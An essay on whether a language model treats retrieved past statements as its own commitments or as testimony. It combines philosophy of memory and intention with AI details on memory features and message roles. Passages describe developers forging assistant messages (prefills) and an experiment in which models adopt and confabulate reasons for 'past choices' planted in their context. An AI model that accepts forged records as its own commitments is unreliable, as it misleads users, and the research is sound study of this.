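# Whether a language model treats its retrieved past statements as its own commitments or as testimony

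## When an assistant is shown what it said before

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on language models, which are programs that take in text and produce more of it. Some assistants have a memory feature that saves material from one conversation and supplies it in a later one. Much of that material is about the user, but some may be the assistant's own statements, such as a figure it gave, a view it expressed or a task it agreed to do. When an assistant is shown such a statement, it may stand by it, weigh it as it would anyone else's report, or deny having made it. Philosophers discuss the corresponding attitudes in people in their work on memory, testimony and commitment. More recently, researchers have run experiments that bear on which of these attitudes language models show.

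### Ana's database

An invented case makes the differences concrete. Ana runs the computer systems of an online shop. In March she asks an assistant which of two databases to use, and it tells her three things. Database A handles 10,000 writes a second, a write being one act of saving data. Given the choice, it would take A over B. And it will check her backup plan before proposing any change. So Ana has a factual claim, an opinion and a promise. In June she opens a new conversation to prepare for a sale, and the memory feature puts all three statements back in front of the model. Its replies might go like this:

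| What it said in March | Standing by it | Weighing it as a report | Disowning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handles 10,000 writes a second | "Yes, A will cope. As I told you, it handles 10,000 a second." | "There is a note from March with a figure of 10,000. It has no source, so run a test before the sale." | "That figure isn't mine, and I can't vouch for it." |
| It would choose A over B | "I'd still choose A." | "The record shows a preference for A in March, which counts a little in its favour." | "Whoever preferred A, it wasn't me." |
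| It will check the backup plan before proposing any change | "Before I suggest anything, show me your backup plan. I promised to check it." | "According to the note, you were told to expect a check of your backups." | "That was another conversation. Nothing in it binds me." |

A speaker who stands by a statement treats it as a commitment, which holds until the speaker withdraws it. The speaker owes either reasons for the statement or an acknowledgement of having changed it. Someone who weighs a statement as a report treats it as testimony, which is evidence worth believing as far as its source is reliable. Disowning a statement includes flatly denying it and, more mildly, setting it aside as somebody else's.

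An assistant could tell Ana "A handles 10,000 writes a second, as I told you" or "according to a note from March, A handles 10,000 writes a second." She gets the same figure from both replies and may plan her sale the same way, but the replies differ in what the assistant has to answer for. Suppose she then runs a test and A manages 6,000. An assistant that stood by the figure now has to dispute her test, explain where the 10,000 came from, or concede that it was wrong. An assistant that passed on a note has learned that the note was unreliable but, like a messenger, doesn't have to defend the figure. This difference only appears when the figure is challenged, so an experimenter who just counts how often a model repeats its earlier answer will miss it.

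An assistant can own a past statement without repeating it. It does this when it says, "I told you 10,000 in March, and I was wrong." If it tells Ana 6,000 in June without mentioning March, she cannot tell whether it changed its mind, took the earlier figure to be someone else's, or never saw it.

The contrast is sharper with the opinion and the promise. A careful engineer can check a figure in her old notes against fresh evidence without disowning anything. But if Ana asks which database the assistant would choose, and it replies with evidence about its preference in March, it has not yet answered her. An assistant could also be certain that the note of its promise to look at her backups is accurate, and still propose a change without looking. Keeping the promise requires more than believing the record, and what more it requires depends on one's theory of commitment.

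### What the model has to work from

Talking to Ana in March did not change the model. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training sets, and *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains that these stay frozen during ordinary use. Calling the model itself "stateless" means only this. Lin separates three things that people call an assistant's memory: what training has left in the weights, the text currently in front of the model, and whatever the product stores outside the model and selectively puts back into that text. Some users who confuse them think the assistant learns from every chat, while others think each reply draws on nothing that came before.

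A session is one conversation, and the context is all the text available to the model as it writes its next words. Text from one session reaches the next only if a system stores it and adds it to the new context. Even within a session, the model has to be given the earlier messages. The developer's software by default resends the full conversation with each request, according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on Claude. When Ana asks a follow-up question in March, the model works from a transcript that includes its own previous answer. If the transcript grows too long, part of it may drop out. OpenAI (2025) warned in the October edition of its Model Spec, the company's public account of how its models should behave, that ChatGPT truncates very long conversations and that users may not know which parts the model can still see.

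Each part of the context has a label that marks its role. OpenAI listed five roles: system for its own messages, developer for those of whoever builds the application, user, tool for the output of programs, and assistant for what the model produced. The application, not the model, attaches the label. OpenAI noted that developers can send "assistant" messages that the model never generated, and Anthropic tells developers that they can write Claude's earlier messages themselves. The assistant label is therefore fair evidence that the model wrote something, but not proof. Text that someone else has placed in the assistant's role is called a prefill. (Anthropic uses the word only for such text at the very end of the context, which the model then continues. Its models since the 4.5 generation reject prefills there, but they still accept invented assistant messages earlier in the context.)

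OpenAI also ranked the roles by authority. It put assistant messages at the bottom, with tool output and quoted text, and gave them no authority as instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the ranking fundamentally unchanged in the edition that replaced this one in October 2026. Under this ranking, the promise made in March to check Ana's backups does not count as an instruction to the model in June. It might still oblige the assistant the way a promise obliges a person, since a person who keeps a promise isn't taking orders from an earlier self either.

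A memory feature stores text that software later puts back into the context. Products do this differently, and the stored text may not be a transcript. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, gives the example of a user whose request for bands like Nirvana became the entry "User likes Nirvana." The text may not identify a speaker either. In *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026), an experiment on memory in AI agents, the model proposes entries and the surrounding software stores and retrieves them. In the simplest version of that store, the entries don't include a source. Ana's figure could come back word for word in the assistant's role, as a quotation inside a system message, or as a bare line, "Database A: 10,000 writes/s". Nobody could tell from the bare line whether the assistant, Ana or a vendor's web page had supplied the figure.

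An assistant without such a feature cannot see earlier sessions, even if its reply suggests otherwise. O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025), in *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, searched programming chats from 2023 and 2024 with an assistant that had no memory between sessions. They found eight in which the user assumed that it did. One user wanted a reminder of an earlier message, and the assistant explained that each interaction was "stateless". Another user's laptop had died during a conversation about physics, and the assistant asked whether the user would like to continue that conversation, as though it had access to it. Eight chats with models of that age are far too few to tell how common either reply was, but the physics case shows that an assistant can sound as if it shares a past with the user when it has none of its past statements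 in its context.

### Can any of it be remembered?

A person who stands by a remark from March usually remembers making it. In June, the model instead has a piece of text, which it reads the same way it reads Ana's question or a web page. If everything from the past arrives as text, can the model remember any of it?

In a single-session experiment, models' reports of an earlier choice depended heavily on what the text said about it. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten. With fixed weights, the text so far determines the model's internal state, and every run had the same text up to that point, so no run could have contained a secret choice that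 the others lacked. When Shkolnikov added a sentence to the context stating that the model's secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%. In another variant, a model actually picked an option and the pick was included in the text. The model's later preference matched that pick in about 99% of cases.

Shkolnikov did not test separate sessions, but the reasoning about fixed weights applies to them too. Suppose Ana asks in June why the assistant preferred A. If the reason was never stored in the text, the model has no record of it. It may produce the same reason again, since the same weights might favour it, or it may compose a new one that fits the choice. Shkolnikov's models gave explanations that matched whatever choice appeared in the text, and they recovered the original reason when the context had already supplied one.

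The same experiment counts against treating consistency as a sign of memory, because the models kept to a choice the experimenter had assigned to them as well as to one of their own. A model can therefore keep to a "past choice" it never made. The two percentages measure slightly different things, so they do not show that the models treated both cases exactly alike.

A model works from text when it uses a retrieved statement, but also when it uses what it told Ana a minute ago or the first half of the sentence it is writing, since each new word depends on the text so far. Anyone who thinks the assistant is committed to the beginning of its sentence while it writes the end therefore accepts that a commitment can persist through text. Someone who argues that every retrieved statement is testimony because the model remembers nothing can reply that a model never remembers anything it has said,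 in any session. Otherwise, they have to identify some further difference between a sentence in progress and a note from March, such as a lost speaker, a lost reason or a change of wording.

The model in June also differs from a stranger who happens on the March transcript. In the simplest case, it has the weights that produced the statement, so whatever inclined it towards A is still in place. But companies replace their models, and Anthropic has already retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own platforms. The assistant Ana talks to in June may have the same name and run on weights that had no part in the March conversation. Whether having the same weights could make reading the transcript a form of remembering depends on what remembering is, and theories of memory disagree about that.

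### What models do, can do and ought to do

We can observe what a model does with Ana's figure by showing it the statement, challenging it, and recording the replies. It is harder to establish what the model can do, because a test may fail to reveal an ability it has. For example, Luo and colleagues asked a model at several points in a guessing game what secret it was holding, and they interpreted its shifting answers as a drifting belief. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the context contained no chosen secret, and almost none when it contained one. This suggests that the models could hold on to a secret, but the earlier test had not given them one.

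Developers have begun to write down what an assistant ought to do. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new edition of the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. Its subsection "consider context carefully" explains, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), how conversations and memories should inform the model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences. Mowshowitz summarises the advice as adjusting to the user's history without overgeneralising from it, overriding the details of a request or giving away private information. This advice concerns what the past reveals about Ana, not what the assistant's own words in March require of it, which may well depend on the statement. The assistant would serve her badly if it stood by an outdated speed figure or disregarded the promise about her backups.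 A published norm is also no evidence that models follow it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article on the new edition, quotes OpenAI's own admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

"Treats as" describes behaviour. A model treats a past statement as its own commitment if it defends the statement under challenge, gives reasons for it, acts on it, and acknowledges the change when it gives the statement up. It treats the statement as testimony if it relies on it more or less depending on what it learns about the source, and if it would handle the same note in the same way under another speaker's name. Lin similarly recommends using words such as "belief" and "intention" only for carefully specified functional roles. Lin also holds that current systems have no phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience. The behavioural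 description does not depend on that claim, and leaves open whether a model experiences anything when it stands by a past statement.

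## Remembering something and reading that one said it

People rely on their own past much as they rely on other people. A woman who believes a museum is on 53rd Street sets off without checking, whether she looked it up last year or a friend told her this morning. Some philosophers conclude that memory is a kind of testimony, in which a person receives a report from their earlier self and trusts it as far as that self seems reliable. Their opponents hold that remembering preserves the belief itself, so there is no report to assess. The dispute matters for Ana's assistant because it does receive its figure from March as a report. If human memory works the same way, the assistant is doing what people do when they remember. If it doesn't, reading the figure may be no more like remembering than reading somebody else's notes is.

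### Keeping a belief in use

*Content Preservation* (Burge 1993) begins from a remark by Descartes about long proofs. A mathematician who reaches the last step can no longer hold all the earlier ones in mind at once and only remembers having gone through them. Her proof still doesn't seem to need a further premise, such as "I remember proving step three, and my memory is reliable," because that would make a theorem in geometry depend on psychological experiments about the reliability of memory.

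Burge answers that memory adds no premise. As McGrath (2007) explains in *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, what Burge calls preservative memory retains a claim along with its force, meaning that the thinker goes on holding the claim true and can use it again. It also retains whatever justification the claim had. At step forty, the mathematician reasons from "this number is even," not from "I concluded earlier that this number is even."

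McGrath reads Burge as extending this beyond proofs, so that a belief someone acquired rationally stays rational, and one she acquired irrationally stays irrational, unless she gains some special reason for or against it. Michael Dummett had a similar view of an eyewitness who later remembers what he saw. In a line quoted in Dokic's *Is Memory Purely Preservative?* (2001), Dummett says that his present knowledge "simply is the knowledge I had as an eyewitness, maintained in being." Dokic adds that if memory were a source of knowledge in its own right, the witness would acquire the same knowledge every time he recalled the scene, which seems absurd.

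An assistant with preservative memory might tell Ana, "A handles 10,000 writes a second and you expect 7,000, so it will cope." Its reasons would not include the fact that it gave this figure in March. An assistant that treated the figure as testimony would rely on two further claims, that it gave the figure in March and that its figures are usually right. Ana couldn't tell from the wording of the reply which the assistant was doing, since people who rely on testimony often leave out the source too.

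### The detective's diary

David James Barnett's *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015) argues that the answer is no. Barnett imagines a detective who studies some clues and concludes that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later the detective tells the chief of police that it was Plum, without thinking back through the clues. Years later, after forgetting the whole case, he finds an old diary in which he had written that it was Plum. On what Barnett calls the diary model of memory, the detective is already in the same position when he talks to the chief as when he reads the diary. He notices that he seems to remember that it was Plum, and whether he should believe it depends on his grounds for thinking his apparent memories reliable.

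Barnett first argues that this gets the psychology wrong. You believe that your friend has a certain name even while you are thinking about lunch. You have no impression of remembering the name then, so your belief can't rest on one. It would be strange if the belief gained a new basis each time the name crossed your mind and lost it afterwards. Similarly, the clues remain the detective's reasons for suspecting Plum while he attends to other things, including when he talks to the chief. By the time he opens the diary years later, he has long had no view about who the murderer was. Reading it gives him a new belief with a new basis, which is that the diary names Plum. The chief would have the same basis if he read that page.

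The difference in justification then follows from a principle Barnett calls Connection, on which reasons justify a person's belief only if the person holds it for those reasons. While the detective remembers the clues, he holds his belief because of them, so its justification depends on whether they were good. Once he has forgotten them and read the diary, its justification depends on how much reason he has to trust the diary, even if the clues are written on a page he hasn't read.

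Barnett tests this on pairs of claims. In one pair, Sherlock has good reasons for what he tells you and Clouseau has bad reasons for what he tells you, but you have no evidence that favours either man. If you were justified in believing only Sherlock, you ought to believe his claim and withhold belief from Clouseau's. But that would be irrational, since you can see no difference between them, so it can't be what you ought to do. Your two beliefs must therefore be equally justified or equally unjustified.

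The result changes with memory. On Monday you form a belief for good reasons, and on Tuesday you form another for bad ones. On Wednesday you have forgotten nothing, and you recall both conclusions without going over the reasons. You can still examine the bad reasons, so you could sensibly give up Tuesday's belief and keep Monday's. Suppose instead that you wrote both conclusions in a diary, forgot everything, and today read the conclusions without the reasons. You are then in the same position as with Sherlock and Clouseau, even though you wrote both entries yourself.

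So Barnett distinguishes remembering something from reading it in a diary, even one's own diary. A retrieved statement would not count as a memory just because the assistant made it. In March, Ana's assistant might have stored the speed figure from a careful benchmark and a warning about database B from a forum rumour, without recording where either came from. Reading only those two lines in June, it would have no grounds for trusting one more than the other.

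Defenders of the diary model include Descartes, Roderick Chisholm and John Pollock. Pollock pointed out that people can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so they rarely have a whole argument in mind. He held that a person's reasons for a recalled conclusion can't include premises she isn't currently thinking of. Barnett objects that stored beliefs would then hardly be beliefs. Someone who has long held a philosophical view can state it when asked without rehearsing her arguments, and we don't think her only reason at that moment is an impression of remembering it.

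### When the reasons are gone

Barnett deliberately sticks to easy cases, in which a person retains both a belief and the evidence for it over a short time. But people forget much of their evidence, and a memory feature may store a conclusion without its grounds. McGrath describes someone who believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War. The belief is false, and it came from a six-year-old whom she had good reason to doubt. She has since forgotten where she got it, and now holds it alongside her other beliefs about Roman history. If her justification depends on how she acquired the belief, she ought to give it up. McGrath finds this implausible, because the Hannibal belief seems to her as good as the true ones, and she would have no reason to drop it while keeping them.

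Matthew Frise's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* surveys the replies to such cases. On the strict view, which the philosopher Jackson sums up as "garbage in, garbage out", forgetting that a belief was badly founded cannot improve it. Jennifer Lackey disagrees, because someone who knows that she generally forms beliefs with care has some reason to trust a belief whose origin she has forgotten, even if she formed that one carelessly.

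Lackey's position offers the best defence of the analogy between memory and testimony. Burge and Dummett also compared the two, arguing that each passes justification from an earlier holder to a later one. The case of Sherlock and Clouseau is a problem for their version, which makes a listener's justification depend on reasons she can't access. Lackey's defence doesn't need that version. She describes a teacher who rejects evolution but, because it is her job, tells her pupils that humans descend from earlier hominids. Lackey argues that the pupils can come to know this from her. If so, testimony can leave a listener better placed than the speaker, just as memory can leave someone better placed than she was when she formed the belief.

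The teacher's case is useful for thinking about an assistant because it allows a statement to be worth trusting whatever the speaker believed. We can treat the model's figure from March as evidence without deciding whether the model believed it then. A person who has forgotten her grounds for a conclusion is plausibly in much the same position as a diary reader, with only the conclusion and a general sense of how careful she is. The comparison with a diary reader is much weaker for the mathematician in the middle of her proof, who uses the earlier step itself rather than her record of getting steps right.

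McGrath's own solution, epistemic conservatism, is that having a belief already gives a person some reason to keep it, as long as nothing counts against it. Frise raises a difficulty with the case of Vic, whom a demon creates as an exact mental copy of a man called Ric. If Ric's stored beliefs are justified, Vic's should be too, but Vic did not exist a moment ago, so he had no beliefs to keep. A new session begins in a similar position, because software loads its notes all at once. Conservatism can justify the assistant's reliance on the figure only if some believer has held it since March.

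### An invitation from an earlier self

Edward Hinchman (2020), in *The Role of Assurance in Judgment and Memory*, keeps the comparison with testimony but explains testimony differently. A friend who tells you something gives you evidence, as her diary would if you read it, but she also invites you to trust her. Someone who overhears her gets the evidence without the invitation. Hinchman argues that a judgement contains a similar invitation. When you judge that something is so, you expect to go on trusting yourself about it after you have lost the evidence. When you later remember it, you accept the invitation by trusting the earlier judgement rather than merely calculating how reliable it was.

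Hinchman gives the example of Elisa, a teenager in a newspaper report whose doctors wrongly told her that a lump in her breast was benign. She believed them at first, but the lump was still there every morning, and she kept telling herself "it was nothing." Hinchman argues that by then she no longer judged that it was nothing, because she couldn't imagine sincerely telling anyone else so. If you couldn't invite imagined listeners to trust you on a question, you are in no position to invite your later self to do so, though Hinchman doesn't mean that people literally reassure themselves.

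Hinchman admits that Elisa's doubts can be explained as a response to evidence, and many philosophers of testimony think that evidence is all a speaker ever provides. The main argument that a speaker provides more than evidence concerns concepts. In the film *Gaslight*, a husband manipulates his wife into distrusting her good memory, and she recovers when a detective takes her at her word. Hinchman suggests, as one possible reading, that she had begun to fear that she misunderstood the word "authority", and that marriage might give a husband authority over what his wife remembers. The detective's trust reassures her that he understands the word as she does. Hinchman concludes, against Burge, that memory does not simply preserve a belief; keeping a belief stable is an achievement, which includes retaining its meaning when circumstances change.

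Ana's figure could become wrong in this way even if the number stayed the same. If a "write" meant one saved order in March, and her team now counts a batch of a hundred orders as one write, "10,000 writes a second" now means something different. An assistant that stood by its earlier judgement would have to notice the change, or at least respond when Ana pointed it out.

### Otto's notebook and someone else's past

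Barnett's argument relies on a boundary between what is inside and outside a mind. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a mind can extend beyond the head. Their example is Otto, who has chronic memory loss and keeps a notebook of what he learns. In Barnett's version, a trusted source tells Otto on Monday that the museum is on 53rd Street, and he writes down both the address and the source. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday he looks up the address but not the source. Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed all along that the museum was on 53rd Street, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

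Barnett doubts that it does, but works out what would follow. If Otto believed the address on Tuesday, he presumably believed it for a reason. He hadn't looked in the notebook yet, so the reason must have been the trusted source. His reason would then be the same when he looks up the address on Wednesday, so he would be remembering it. The detective's diary doesn't qualify even on Clark and Chalmers's view, because the detective had lost it for years, whereas Otto uses his notebook habitually and systematically.

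A memory feature resembles Otto's notebook more than the lost diary if the software consults it in every session and the assistant routinely relies on the results. What corresponds to Otto is less clear. The figure comes from outside the assistant if "the assistant" means the model at work in one session, but it has been part of the assistant since March if the term also covers the store and the search software.

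Even on the wider reading, one would have to show that the stored line works like a belief. A belief about A's speed would affect advice about hardware and costs as well as answers about speed. The stored line affects only the replies for which the software retrieves it. An occasional failure to retrieve the line would prove little, since people also fail to recall things at the right moment. But if the line came back only when Ana typed the word "writes", it would be hard to argue that the assistant had believed it all along.

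A record may also leave open whose past it comes from. In *Persons and Their Pasts*, Shoemaker (1970) observed that if you have a full and accurate memory of shouting, you can't be wrong in thinking that you were the person who shouted. You may, however, accurately remember another man shouting and still be wrong about who he was. Shoemaker then introduced quasi-memory, which is like memory except that the past experience need not have been one's own. A being with quasi-memories from several lives would have to find out which of them came from its own life.

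Klein and Nichols reported that the memories of a patient known as R.B. lacked the usual sense of "mineness", a case Rebecca Roache discusses in *Memory and Mineness in Personal Identity*. In *Further thoughts on memory*, Sven Bernecker quotes a patient who came to "own" memories one at a time until, after about eight months, they all seemed to be owned. Bernecker takes such findings to cast doubt on the claim that memory presupposes personal identity, but not to prove that memory is a kind of quasi-memory. The findings rest on patients' reports of their own experience, which are weak evidence for a general theory.

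An assistant that relies on a retrieved statement can still make the mistake that Shoemaker describes. The stored line about database A can be completely accurate while the assistant is wrong to think that the figure was its own. Even "quasi-memory" may overstate what the assistant has, since quasi-memory involves recalling an experience as if from the inside, and a line of text doesn't provide that.

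Dokic gives a closer example, in which someone broke a leg as a small child and knows about it only from his parents. He remembers that it happened and that it was painful, but not the accident or the pain itself. Dokic calls this factual memory, as distinct from episodic memory of the event, and points out that it need not include where the information came from. So the assistant might still have factual memory without any inner record of March, if it has kept the information as a belief.

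### Reviving a memory and standing in for one

American courts distinguish between a note that revives a witness's memory and a note that replaces it. A witness who has forgotten a detail may look at a note she made. If she then remembers the detail, she puts the note aside and testifies from memory, and her testimony is the evidence. Lawyers call this refreshing her recollection. If she still doesn't remember, the note's contents would ordinarily be hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts, even though she wrote the note herself.

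The Federal Rules of Evidence include an exception to the hearsay rule for a "recorded recollection." The witness must once have known about the matter but now remember too little to testify fully and accurately. She must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in her mind, and it must accurately reflect what she knew. Her side may then read the record aloud, but only the opposing side may offer it as an exhibit.

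The note from March could work either way for Ana's assistant. If the model's training data included published benchmarks for database A, reading "10,000 writes/s" might lead it to produce the hardware and settings behind the figure, which the note doesn't mention. This would resemble refreshing a recollection, except that it would bring back knowledge from training rather than a memory of talking to Ana.

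The extra details might also be inventions, since Shkolnikov's models readily explained choices the experimenter had assigned to them. An experimenter could check the details against the published benchmarks and also change the note to 14,000. A witness whose memory has revived can say that her note is wrong, and a model that could really draw on the benchmark should be able to do the same.

If reading the note brings nothing back, the note can only stand in for a memory, and the assistant can't meet the court's requirements for that use. The witness can testify that she made the record and that it was accurate at the time, but the assistant in June can't vouch for either because it has no recollection of March. The company's logs might show which model wrote the line, but not whether the figure was right.

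### What would count as remembering in Ana's case

These theories are mostly about belief, so they apply more directly to the speed figure than to the assistant's preference or its promise. The figure seems much like an entry in a diary, because the model has no access to anything from March until the software supplies the line. One reply is that the model may just use "A handles 10,000 writes a second" in its calculations, without first reasoning "I said this, so it is probably true."

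But people skip that step with testimony too. In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith (1997) compare two ways Ben might learn the time, from his friend Mary and from a clock. Either way, he simply comes to believe that it is three o'clock, without first forming a belief about the sounds or numerals and then reasoning about their reliability. His justification for believing what Mary told him still depends on her having spoken, so he would lose it if he found out that he had hallucinated her remark. By contrast, someone who has understood a proof of Pythagoras's theorem would still be justified in believing the theorem after learning that the diagram was a hallucination.

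An experimenter could try something similar in June by telling the assistant that the stored line is corrupt and came from another customer's account. If the assistant drops the figure, it was relying on that line, however directly it had adopted the figure. If the assistant keeps the figure, it may have independent support for it from training, or it may be ignoring the correction.

For Burge, remembering the figure would require a thinker that accepted it in March and still accepts it in June, with its original justification preserved. An experimenter could test whether the assistant uses the figure itself as a premise, but would also need some reason to treat the two sessions as one thinker's continuing thought. That continuity is easier to accept within the March session. If the assistant worked out the figure and used it ten lines later, the working was still in its context. Like someone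 in one of Barnett's easy cases, it had both the conclusion and the reasons for it, although it had them as text.

Barnett would ask whether the assistant still holds the figure in June on the basis of the evidence it had in March. Suppose the figure came from a vendor's benchmark that the vendor has since withdrawn. When Ana mentions this, an assistant that holds the figure because of the benchmark should see that the figure is now in doubt. An assistant that has only the stored figure would see no connection. Storing the words "source: vendor's benchmark" would let it respond correctly, but Barnett could reply that it has merely read one more diary entry. The test is therefore informative only if we can also say whether the store is part of the assistant's mind, which is the question the Otto case raises.

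Defenders of the diary model need to find much less. They would want reason to think that the retrieved line matches what the assistant said in March and that the assistant's statements about databases are generally true. An assistant that met these conditions would have the same standing as a person who remembers, because the diary model already treats human remembering as reading a record. Lackey's version of the analogy would focus on how reliable the assistant's statements are, whatever it believed when it made them.

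Hinchman's account sets one condition for the assistant in March and another in June. In March it must have offered the figure as something to rely on later, and one sign of this would be that it was ready to give the same figure to anyone else who asked. In June it must take the figure on trust but be ready to stop trusting it, for example if it learns that Ana's team has changed what it counts as a write. A model that repeats whatever the note contains would not meet the June condition, because it would rely just as readily on a figure that someone had forged in its name.

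## What makes a past statement binding on the one who made it

Being bound by a past statement is separate from remembering it. A woman finds a lunch appointment in her diary, in her own handwriting, and has no memory of agreeing to it, but her friend still expects her, and she ought to go or cancel. A man who resolved last night to give up gambling may remember the resolution and go to the casino anyway. Ana's assistant might therefore be committed to what it told her in March even if it remembers nothing. The philosophical work on this question deals with decisions and intentions as well as beliefs, and it bears most directly on the assistant's opinion that it would choose database A over database B.

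### Making up one's mind

In *Authority and Estrangement*, a book on self-knowledge, Richard Moran calls a question theoretical when a person answers it by discovering a state of mind she already has. For example, a woman asked how she feels about an old friend may look for clues in how she has behaved towards him. Moran calls a question deliberative when she answers it by reaching a conclusion, as when she is asked whether she thinks she will reach the station on time and looks at the clock and the traffic.

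A traveller on her way to the station can find out whether she believes she will be on time for her train by working out whether she will be. Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, says that an answer reached this way meets the Transparency Condition, and he defines an avowal as an answer that meets it. She needs no evidence about herself to make an avowal, but it commits her to more than a description of herself. If the train has already left, she is wrong about the world, even though she described her own belief correctly.

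Moran (2004), in *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, argues that she may answer a question about her beliefs by considering the traffic, though the two are different subjects, as long as her view of the reasons really does determine what she believes. If it didn't, she could conclude that she would be late and still have to find out whether she believed it. The philosopher Jane Heal objected that factors beyond our control form many of our beliefs. Moran agrees, and claims only that people can sometimes settle what they believe by weighing reasons.

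Moran describes a patient in therapy who becomes convinced, on good evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone from her childhood. But when she considers whether this person did betray her, she concludes that they didn't. She can report the feeling but can't avow it, and that would be true even if she could read her own mind infallibly. If she were told that the betrayal never happened, she could agree and say that this has no bearing on what she feels, whereas someone who avowed the feeling would have a reason to give it up.

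Moran also denies that a person can use her own belief as evidence. If a reliable neighbour believes it is raining, that is some evidence of rain, and she can trust or mistrust him. But if she is so unsure that she needs further evidence, she no longer has a settled belief, and an unsettled belief is poor evidence of anything. Moran relates this to Moore's paradox, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The statement "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" may be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it.

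When Ana asks which database the assistant would choose, it avows a preference if it answers by considering databases A and B. If it replies that its notes contain a preference for A, then, like the patient, it has accurate information about an attitude it hasn't adopted.

### The gambler's resolution

Moran's main example for decisions is the gambler in Jean-Paul Sartre's *Being and Nothingness*, who has sincerely resolved to stop gambling. While he endorses the resolution, it settles what he will do. But he knows he has broken such resolutions before, and when he looks at this one as a fact about himself, he sees a psychological state of a certain strength. Sartre has him realise that the resolution is now only "a memory of an idea, a memory of a feeling".

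In Moran's reading, the gambler wants his resolution to carry him along like a machine he has set in motion. It can't, because the resolution is evidence that he will quit only while he still endorses it. If he turns to his psychology for reassurance because his reasons for quitting no longer seem enough, he shows that he is no longer resolved, and so he no longer has that evidence.

His wife doesn't have this problem. She can treat his resolution as a fact about him and plan the household budget around it, even if she thinks his reasons for it were silly. Moran cites David Hume's prisoner, who sees that his jailer's will is as solid an obstacle as the prison walls and chooses to work on the stone instead. A person's own decision can't be this kind of obstacle to him, because he can always revoke it.

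The same goes for deciding by the toss of a coin. Someone who can't choose between two jobs may let a coin decide, then feel uneasy and toss it again "to make sure". The second toss is pointless, because either the first one committed him or he is free to ignore the second one too. Ana could reasonably ask the assistant her question five times and count the answers, because they are evidence to her. But if the assistant polled itself this way to find out what it preferred, it would be making the same mistake as the man who tosses again.

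*Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) gives a modern version of the gambler. A friend comes into some money and says that he will gamble it away. When you suggest better uses for it, he agrees that they are better, but insists that he was only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. His prediction may be a good one, but he is speculating about his own conduct when it is his to decide.

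Moran also recognises the opposite evasion, in which a person tells everyone to forget his record because he hereby renounces it. Elizabeth Anscombe observed that the way to contradict someone who announces "I am going to bed at midnight" is to say "You won't, for I am going to stop you", not to point out that he never keeps such resolutions. Moran adds that the speaker must still take his record of breaking them seriously, because he has told people something about the future that they may count on.

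A person can also observe herself without avoiding responsibility. Heal describes someone who is asked to take on a burdensome task and thinks back to an earlier failure to judge whether others can rely on her. Moran accepts that she is acting responsibly. He thinks the trouble begins when a person reopens a question while still relying on his old answer as if it were settled.

People do carry out decisions without remaking them, contrary to Sartre's own, more extreme conclusion that the gambler must remake his resolution from nothing each time. If he were right, no past decision would bind anyone, and the assistant's opinion in March could matter in June only as evidence.

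### Leaving a question closed

Michael Bratman's explanation starts from the limits on people's time and attention. People make plans so that they don't have to work everything out at the moment of action. According to *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his collected essays, he thinks that plans by nature govern later behaviour once adopted and take a special reason to give up. He calls this resistance to reconsideration the stability of intention.

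Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, tests the idea on another of Sartre's characters, a young man who must either stay with his mother or join the Free French. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. Each choice expresses something he values, and he doesn't think either value outweighs the other, so neither choice is a mistake when he makes it. But by switching between them, he fails to govern his life over time.

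Bratman first argues for this verdict by saying that plans are for settling questions. He admits a critic could reply that plans need to settle a question only while the planner still thinks the reasons strongly favour the plan, and the young man never thought so. Second, Bratman compares a person at different times to people acting together. Partners in a joint project each intend it to succeed partly through the other's intentions, and they fit their detailed plans together. Someone who chooses a strategy the day before an interview and follows it under pressure is related to her earlier self in a similar way. Bratman doesn't think the two selves strike a bargain, because the earlier one won't be there to respond if the later one breaks it.

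Richard Holton focuses on resolutions, which are intentions a person forms to withstand desires she expects to have later. The gambler's resolution now looks feeble to him, but he made it for just this kind of evening, so he learns nothing new from how it looks. Holton argues that it can be rational for him to refuse to reconsider, even if he would change his mind if he thought it over at the table.

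Hinchman (2014) also argues that people form intentions partly so that their earlier perspective will override their later one. It can therefore be rational for someone to follow through on a plan she would drop if she deliberated again. Hinchman explains this through trust, as he does with memory. In *Trust and Will*, he argues that you can't trust an earlier self whom you judge unworthy of trust, but you don't first have to establish that this self is trustworthy. In *What On Earth Was I Thinking*, Hinchman (2017) adds that a person who intends something aims to avoid the regret of having trusted an earlier self who turns out not to have spoken for her.

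Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, objects that trust alone doesn't explain what makes the earlier self trustworthy. Ferrero compares a past decision to delegated work. The earlier self did the deliberating, and the later self normally accepts the result without repeating it. She is justified in doing so on these conditions:

- The earlier self was not irrational or weak-willed when she decided.
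- The later self is in no better position to deliberate than the earlier one was.
- The earlier self judged the matter by the cares and values that the later self has.
- The later self could expect to reach the same decision if she deliberated again under conditions as good as the earlier ones.

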